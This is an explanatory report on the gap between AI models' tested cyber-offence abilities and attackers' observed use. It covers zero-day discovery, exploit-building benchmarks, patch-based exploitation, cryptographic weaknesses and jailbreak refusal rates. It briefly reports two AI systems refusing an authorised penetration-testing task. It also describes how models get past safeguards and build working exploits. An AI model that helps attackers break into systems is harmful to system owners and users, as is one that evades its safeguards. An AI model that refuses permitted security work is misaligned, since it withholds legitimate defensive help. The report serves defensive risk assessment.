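# Capability overhang in cyber offence: what AI models can do in tests and what attackers have been seen to do

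## What does a capability overhang in cyber offence mean?

A capability overhang is a gap between what existing AI models can do and what people are using them to do. In cyber offence, which means breaking into, spying on or damaging other people's computer systems, the people using them are attackers. A large gap would matter because attackers could close it with models that already exist.

Two publications from late 2026 show the gap between what AI models can do in tests and what attackers have been seen to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help. A week earlier, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that advises British organisations on defending themselves, had described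 the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). "None of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel," it wrote, as the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two NCSC titles are compatible because the first describes what attackers did and the second describes what models can do.

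### Senses of "overhang"

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, was describing capability overhangs in his newsletter by late 2022. In *Import AI 321* (2023), written the week OpenAI released GPT-4, he argued that GPT-4 had one, as GPT-3 had. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors on difficult benchmarks, accepted images as well as text, and could take in far longer documents. Nobody at OpenAI or its partner companies had explored what these gains made possible together, so users would find out over the following years. Clark expected the first applications to be "the comparatively dumb ones". He pointed out that nobody could know at release the full range of plausible misuses.

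That usage covers both abilities nobody has found yet and abilities people know about but do not use. For cyber offence, it helps to separate the two. The first is usually called under-elicitation. Elicitation means drawing an ability out of a model through better instructions, further training or better software around it.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, used the phrase "cyber-AI capability overhang" to refer to under-elicitation, which means getting less out of a model than it can do. He was discussing an experiment in which researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI had ten security professionals and a number of AI systems look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals found 49 distinct, valid weaknesses between them, and each found from 3 to 13. ARTEMIS, software the researchers had written to get more out of existing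 models, performed at a similar level to the professionals, and some versions cost $18 an hour against $60 for a human tester. Three existing AI systems found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early on. A score of zero can therefore reflect a refusal or clumsy software rather than the underlying model's ability. Researchers disagree about how much ability is still hidden in this way, because developers now train models directly on long technical tasks, and that training may bring out much of what testers once had to draw out by hand.

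Hardware overhang is a separate idea that comes from forecasting advanced AI. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation in which enough computers exist to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software for them. Once someone writes it, many such systems could appear at almost the same time. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, the earliest powerful systems are costly and remain rare. A cyber overhang differs because the software already exists and works. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay from the GPT-3 period, used "overhang" more loosely still, for a time when people could build transformative AI but have not done so because nobody has realised it is possible.

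In all of these uses, something builds up behind an obstacle and then comes through at once. For cyber offence, that suddenness is a hypothesis, and using the word "overhang" is not evidence for it. The gap could also close slowly, or come to matter much less because defenders fix the weaknesses first.

### Weaknesses, intrusions and attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to break security. An exploit is a working means of using that flaw to gain access or control. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate tasks, and many flaws never yield a usable exploit.

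A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the software's maintainers are unaware of it, because they have had no days to fix it. Once they learn of it, they write a correction, called a patch, which the owner of each affected system then has to install. After public disclosure the flaw is called an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure, and attackers can still exploit it on any system that lacks the patch. The patch gap is the time between the release of a patch and its installation on affected systems. Attackers who rely on N-days can skip the original research, but they need a target whose owner has been slow to install the patch.

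One exploit seldom gets an attacker everything. The American consultancy Booz Allen, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), divides an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: gathering information about the target.
2. Initial access: getting in at all.
3. Foothold: establishing a stable presence.
4. Credential access: obtaining passwords or other proofs of identity.
5. Privilege escalation: gaining higher-level rights on a system.
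6. Lateral movement: reaching further systems in the network.
7. Objective: typically control of the domain, the part of the network that governs everyone's accounts.

Completing a whole attack is much harder than completing any one of its stages. An attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of seven stages, and no retries, would complete the attack about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48). Retries raise that chance considerably, and an AI model can make many of them without tiring.

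Attackers fall roughly into states, organised criminals and lone operators. States spy and sabotage, and can pay for skilled staff and long preparation. Criminal groups want money, which they get through extortion, fraud and selling stolen data. Lone operators have mixed motives and usually the least to spend. In a post quoted by Futurescot, the NCSC lists hostile states and organised crime first among those disrupting services and exposing data. British officials attribute most nationally significant attacks on the country to hostile states, according to The Record, a security news site. In the annual review chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change such attackers' aims but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale. If that is right, an attacker's existing aims are a fair guide to which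 AI capabilities that attacker will adopt.

### Tests and models

Most of the systems under test are agents, meaning models that run tools and take many steps towards a goal. The software around the model matters a great deal, as the ARTEMIS experiment showed. Booz Allen goes further and argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because an attacker deploys the model with tools and some degree of autonomy. The firm sells cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in urging faster spending on it, but its technical point holds regardless.

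The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle with a checkable answer, usually a hidden piece of text. These tasks are easy to score and to compare across models, but they resemble real attacks less than they seem to. The security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, observes that most of these puzzles are considerably harder than real attacks, because criminals want easy money and take the simplest route to it. The puzzles are also shorter and tidier than an intrusion into a working network.

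A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely run a multi-step attack. Ranges vary widely in difficulty. AISI built one, The Last Ones, to imitate a small, weakly defended company. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately plant any way in.

Developers use results like these to assign risk ratings. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one above "High", if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use and build working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

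A handful of models from 2026 account for much of the evidence:

- Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026).
- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026), the first model to complete The Last Ones.
- GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, earlier than GPT-6 Astra), which OpenAI rated High and which failed every attempt at Zero Energy.
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, second half of 2026), for which OpenAI's preliminary tests could not rule out Critical.
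- GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026), which solved Zero Energy in every completed run, as GPT-6 Astra did.

### From tested capability to observed use

Comparing test results with news reports requires distinguishing four quantities. Tested capability is what a model achieves in evaluations, often with its safeguards (the refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans meant to prevent misuse) switched off. Accessible capability is the part of this that a given attacker can obtain and run, so it differs between attackers. It includes whatever open-weight models can do, since anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. Attacker use is what attackers do with AI, whether or not anyone notices. Observed use is the part of attacker use that somebody detects, recognises as involving AI and makes public.

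Writing T, A, U and O for the four in that order, the distance from the laboratory to the headlines splits into three steps:

T − O = (T − A) + (A − U) + (U − O)

The overhang is T − U, the sum of the first two steps. Comparing test scores with incident reports gives T − O, which overstates the overhang by the amount of attacker use that has gone unnoticed. Under-elicitation makes the overhang look too small. If testers have missed part of what a model can do, T is too low, and an attacker who is better at drawing out its abilities could get more from it than any published test suggests. The four quantities have no common unit, so the equation helps keep track of the parts of the gap but cannot be filled in with numbers.

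When nobody has seen attackers do a particular thing with AI, current models may be unable to do it, attackers may be unable to obtain the capability, they may be able to obtain it but not want it, or they may already be using it unnoticed. These explanations lead to different forecasts. A capability that attackers cannot obtain will stay out of use for as long as the controls hold, but they could start using one they do not currently need as soon as their circumstances change.

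Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive ability, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. If no AI agent has broken into a fully hardened system in the wild, the reason may simply be that models can't yet do it. That may soon change, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, succeeded.

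Access is a separate obstacle that the Zero Energy runs did not test, because AISI had the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on one company's set of test requests, but the 8.5% that got through still leaves an opening for an attacker with time to keep trying. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so two people using the same model may not have the same capability available.

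In September 2026, Sanabria saw little evidence that attackers were routinely creating zero-days with AI. His "best guess" was that opportunistic criminals don't need to, because they still profit well from flaws that are years old. He expected them to adopt AI quickly if it became good enough to do the entire job. His reasoning about incentives is plausible, but he supports it partly by noting that nobody had yet seen a rise in zero-day use, which would also be true if a rise had gone undetected.

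Reporting from autumn 2026 shows how slowly attackers' use of AI becomes visible. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet been observed. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that it said had begun in September. These statements do not strictly conflict, since AI-assisted attacks can multiply while remaining a small share of all attacks. But public accounts still trailed the trend by weeks, even though the NCSC, according to Martin, described the activity as noisy and easy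 to detect. The NCSC also warned, he reported, that this might change if future tools put stealth first. An attacker working quietly with a stronger model would be less likely to appear in the agency's figures.

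## Can current models find vulnerabilities that nobody knew about?

AI models have found previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days) in some of the most heavily tested software in the world. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new to the latest models and whether cheap models that anyone can download also have it.

Previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, are a better test of a model's ability than public ones, which it may simply remember from its training data. Partly for that reason, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues turned from standard benchmarks to real software when they tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), they reported that the model could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities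 in about a month of testing. In almost every case, the model worked without human help after an initial instruction.

The oldest flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library that testers have long fed random input to make it crash. However, a flaw's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

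The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the total is the fairer price. It doesn't include the work of people who checked the findings. Even so, a well-funded criminal group could afford such a search.

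Outsiders could verify very little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some findings instead. These will let anyone confirm later that the company had a finding by a certain date, but not that the finding is correct. The main evidence of quality came from security contractors hired by Anthropic, who reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. The contractors received the most severe findings first, so the 198 were probably not a representative sample.

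### How the count has grown

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside the model, as a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

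Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On its public disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for its models' findings up to 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported to maintainers without the outside review | 3,225 |

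The first figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws before anyone has checked them. The outside firms had reviewed only about one in six. "Confirmed as real" includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer does not intend to fix. The number of reports to maintainers fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many of its findings were duplicates of one another.

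Reviewers have confirmed the model's findings as real more often than they have agreed with its severity ratings. Of 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers working with Anthropic confirmed by May that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. About five months into the programme, Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%. The samples differ, so these figures don't establish a trend, but April's 89% agreement looks like a poor guide to the rest of the findings. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found a discrepancy in Anthropic's published records, with 421 patched findings on its dashboard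 and 202 in its detailed ledger.

A cautious reader can ignore the large totals and count only findings with a public identifier. There were 733 of these identifiers in November. One flaw can carry two, but that still leaves hundreds of flaws, enough to show that current models can find vulnerabilities nobody knew about.

Companies other than Anthropic have also used AI to find previously unknown vulnerabilities. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, had been doing so since mid-2025. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort counted more than 180 of its finds in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVEs), across over 30 projects. They included all 12 flaws fixed in a single security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, also suggest that this ability is not limited to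 Anthropic.

Separate teams sometimes find the same flaw. VulnCheck described one in OpenSSL that AISLE had reported and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. It is hard to establish that nobody knew about a flaw, because maintainers cannot tell whether an attacker found it before it was reported to them.

### The model or the money?

Publicly reported software flaws rose sharply after April. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement.

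Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cautions against crediting the new model with the rise in flaws found, because spending jumped at the same time. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running models, and OpenAI had started its own effort, Daybreak. The number of flaws found is roughly the number of searches multiplied by the flaws found per search, so a tenfold rise could come entirely from searching ten times as much. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of spending would require comparing old and new models on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models were not already close to the maximum score.

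In Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels of severity, and the newer Mythos Preview produced 595, a little more than twice as many from the same number of runs. But Mythos Preview costs several times as much to use, according to Fort, so an attacker or defender with a fixed budget might find as many crashes with Opus 4.6, at least until repeat runs stopped turning up new ones. A crash is also only a sign of a possible vulnerability.

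XBOW, a company that tests websites for weaknesses, called Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially when working from source code. Epoch AI accepted that the model was clearly better at building exploits, but thought the improvement in discovery was mostly fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws matter.

The spending argument is a reason to worry more about the overhang, though people often cite it as a reason to worry less. If spending accounts for much of the success, models already on sale before April could have found many of the same flaws for anyone willing to pay for enough searches. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

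### Can small models do it too?

If small open-weight models could find the same flaws, restricting access to the largest models would do little to keep the ability from attackers. Fort tested whether they could within days of the Mythos announcement. He took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the code containing each one, added some context, and asked eight mostly small or open models to assess it. All eight spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). Only one of the eight fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and another partly worked it out.

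Performance was also inconsistent. One model gave the FreeBSD flaw the correct severity score but classed the flawed OpenBSD code as sound. Fort concluded that no single model is best at security work and that the system around the model matters most. That system chooses where to look and checks the results, and it is also what AISLE sells.

Commenters in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had already done the hard part, which is searching through a large amount of code to find the flaw. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a writer with a background in penetration testing added that Fort's OpenBSD question contained a strong hint about what to look for. The same essay describes a test by Semgrep, which makes code-scanning products. Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole files containing the two flaws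 and asked them to find vulnerabilities. No model found either flaw in any trial, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not test whether models could search a whole codebase unaided. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using its full system with cheap models, but it has not claimed to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw. The evidence therefore supports only a narrower claim, that cheap models can find fairly straightforward flaws in important software when they are used with a good search system. The evidence that they can find subtle flaws is one model's answer to a leading question.

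The dispute then turned to curl, a data-transfer tool that has been checked unusually thoroughly for security flaws. Mythos Preview found one vulnerability there. Fort replied in the essay's comments that AISLE had afterwards found six more in the corrected code, and *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE found three in FreeBSD after Anthropic's scan. Mythos Preview plainly misses some vulnerabilities, but AISLE uses a range of models, so these results are weak evidence about small ones. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He advises AISLE, as the essay points out. Nearly everyone who has published a test in this dispute has a product to sell or a tie to someone who does.

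### Why false positives matter so much

Two days after publishing, prompted by a reader, Fort gave six of the models the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. The models had caught the flaw in all 18 attempts on the original code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 attempts on the corrected code. These were false positives, or reports of a flaw that isn't there. One model was right in every attempt on both versions.

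Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a real flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 6,670 reports, and a person would have to read 667 of them, on average, to find each real flaw. The error rate on ordinary functions should be much lower, because they resemble flawed code less closely than corrected code does, but even at 1%, false reports would outnumber real ones by ten to one. This is the practical reason confirming a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase.

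Errors in how a program handles memory are easy to check because they can make it crash, and software can then confirm the fault automatically. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these errors, and all 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6 that they had earlier sent to Mozilla were real. A mistake in a program's logic, such as showing one user another's files, may not cause a crash, in which case somebody has to work out whether the behaviour was intended. Near-perfect scores on memory errors may therefore not carry over to logic errors.

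Maintainers' experiences have been mixed. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare thought its false positive rate was better than that of human testers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had expected a long list and got five findings. Garrity reports that three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability that Stenberg's team rated low in severity. The curl team remarked that there weren't many false positives, though they made up most of the findings. Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". However, other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in curl, so there may have been little left to find.

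Poor AI-written reports have been flooding open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Fort blames these reports for the end of curl's scheme of paying outsiders for bug reports. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly, while others asked for its unchecked findings. Anthropic pays six outside firms to review candidate vulnerabilities, but says human review still limits how much it can report. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of its findings.

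Attackers also have to check the flaws a model reports, but this takes them less work. A defender has to deal with the whole list, while an attacker who wants a way into one product can stop at the first flaw that works. Attackers also don't need to convince a busy maintainer that a flaw is real, since they can confirm it themselves with a working exploit.

### Weaknesses in encryption

The flaws described so far are mistakes in particular programs. In 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which many programs rely on. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two results from Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher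 of its type.

Cryptographic results can also be hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to test because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, so it is harder to confirm. A computer-checkable proof helps only if it proves the right statement, and judging that often takes a human expert.

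More serious findings followed in December. On the 2nd, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They said the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027.

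Outside researchers cannot check the result because nobody has published it. The best independent support comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, which had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On the same day, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both statements can be true, because a weakness may make an attack easier than a cipher's designers intended and still leave it far too difficult to carry out. The companies have not disclosed how much easier the weaknesses they found make an attack.

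No public report describes an attack that uses these weaknesses, and almost nobody can obtain the capability from the two companies that found it. The method may not stay secret for long, since two laboratories found it separately and, as Anthropic and OpenAI observed, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and placed it in "the domain of national security". States can prepare before they have the method. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. This takes no AI, and the people who sent the messages may never learn that anyone kept a copy.

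## Can they turn a vulnerability into a working exploit?

The strongest models can now build working exploits, including one for the official release of a widely used web browser. In most published tests, though, they still fail to exploit more than half of the recent flaws. Exploitation lagged behind discovery, then improved abruptly. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 real bugs in Firefox but could almost never exploit them. Mythos Preview, released two months later, succeeded regularly under the same test conditions.

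### From a crash to control

The usual proof of a flaw is an input that makes the program crash. A crash can take a service offline, but it doesn't let an attacker read files or run commands. To do that, the attacker has to make the program go wrong in a precise way, so that it keeps running and does what the attacker wants.

Modern software has defences that make it hard to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. Many programs load into memory at random positions, so an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. Browsers also confine risky code to a sandbox, a walled-off environment meant to keep it from reaching the rest of the computer. An exploit has to get past each defence, and may need several flaws to do so. For example, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that keeps virtual machines apart on shared computers, but could not build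 a working exploit from it.

Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success, so they could not show where models got stuck. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divided exploit building into 16 abilities grouped in five tiers. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, a model received the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it. It had three attempts of up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. V8's normal defences stayed on. Automatic checks used secret values that changed every time, so a model could not score just by claiming success.

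These are the results for five of the nine models, counting a flaw if any of the three attempts got that far:

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
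| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

Reaching the flawed code is little evidence of skill, because the patch shows where the code is. The models differed mainly in whether they could escape the sandbox. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 often gained some control inside it but almost never got out. Mythos Preview got out on about half the flaws and, once out, usually ran its own code.

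The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* suggests that OpenAI could close the gap by spending more on computing, since GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run. Lee and Brumley found little evidence for this. The weaker models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, which one would not expect if they had only needed more time.

Changing the software around the models made some difference. When Lee and Brumley added prompts urging models to keep going, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, but the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. With OpenAI's own coding software, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw. Better prompts and software moved some public models up the middle of the scale, but none came close to Mythos Preview at the top.

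Lee has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities. After reading Mythos Preview's transcripts, he compared it to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder. In one case the model built an exploit that worked almost every time, for a flaw whose public exploits were unreliable. Reliability matters to attackers because they may get only one try. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee as saying that he had once discussed the model's approach with another researcher and dismissed it as too complex.

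Reaching even the top tier of ExploitBench does not amount to controlling a computer. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, liken it to taking over a single browser tab.

### How big was the jump?

In a similar Anthropic test on Firefox, with fewer defences in place, Carlini and colleagues had models try to turn flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts, gaining control of registers, the small stores of data that a processor is working on.

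flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile review of this evidence, objects that the test was not really of Firefox. The models attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's sandbox, and started from 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found. These points are correct, and Anthropic disclosed them. The 181 successes therefore include many repeats, and none of the exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. But Opus 4.6 also had no sandbox to get past, so the objections do not explain the difference between 2 and 181.

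Full control was much rarer when models also had to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues tested models from about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on five levels of severity. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the third and fourth levels a handful of times, and on ten fully patched programs it reached the fifth, complete control over what the program did next. That is about one in 700 starting points with a single run at each, and an attacker could run the model more than once.

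In May, Cheng and colleagues published results from two further tests. One of them, ExploitGym, was built by academic researchers and contained 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Models had two hours to exploit each flaw, with several security defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Including cases where the model exploited a different flaw, the totals were 226 and 36. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited in this way, so a perfect score was probably impossible.

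The other test used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues chose 12 that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the attacks. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. The sample is small, so these totals are less precise than they look. One or two valuable contracts could account for much of the $15 million difference, and there was one contract that only Mythos Preview exploited.

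Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index. The April version of Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend since early 2025 would have reached around November, which puts it about seven months ahead. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

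Some people said at the time that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models scored near zero on its hardest discovery-and-exploitation tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Anthropic reported in June that its next model of this kind, Mythos 5, scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on exploit tests. Anthropic's lead did not last long. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, by September GPT-5.6 Sol had matched the later Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym, with 30.3% against 30.4%, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4%. These scores are not comparable with the May results, because OpenAI used a revised set of 869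 flaws and removed the time limit for its own models.

### Working backwards from a patch

Attackers who rely on N-days can work from the patch, comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and therefore roughly where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models could do this, using 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish.

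| | Firefox engine (18 patches) | Windows kernel (21 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Flaws Mythos Preview could exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws Opus 4.8 could trigger | 11 | 15 |
| Flaws Opus 4.8 could exploit | 2 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 was not far behind at triggering flaws, but it seldom turned them into exploits. In several attempts on Windows, it built most of the parts of an exploit but could not combine them. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit.

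Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. This is fast by earlier standards. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. It is also much less time than the weeks or months many organisations take to install a patch. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

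Microsoft publishes ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for at least one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". An organisation that uses these ratings to decide what to patch first could leave itself exposed.

The exploits alone would not have been enough for an attack. The Firefox test again used the engine without the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits achieve privilege escalation, one of the seven stages of an intrusion. They give an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need to gain initial access some other way.

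Xiao and colleagues show that a skilled attacker could use AI to turn a month of patches into exploits much faster and more cheaply. They also conclude that a lone operator can now do this in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise", but their experiment did not test that. Specialists chose the flaws, prepared the files and built the test machines, and no novice took part. The best evidence that non-specialists can produce exploits comes from Carlini and colleagues, who say that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. These are a company's anecdotes about its own staff, and they don't include how often the model failed.

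### Real products with no planted flaws

When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some old Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs, so its memory of them may have helped. Tests on known flaws also leave out the work of finding one, and real attackers tend to start with a target and have to look for a flaw that will get them in.

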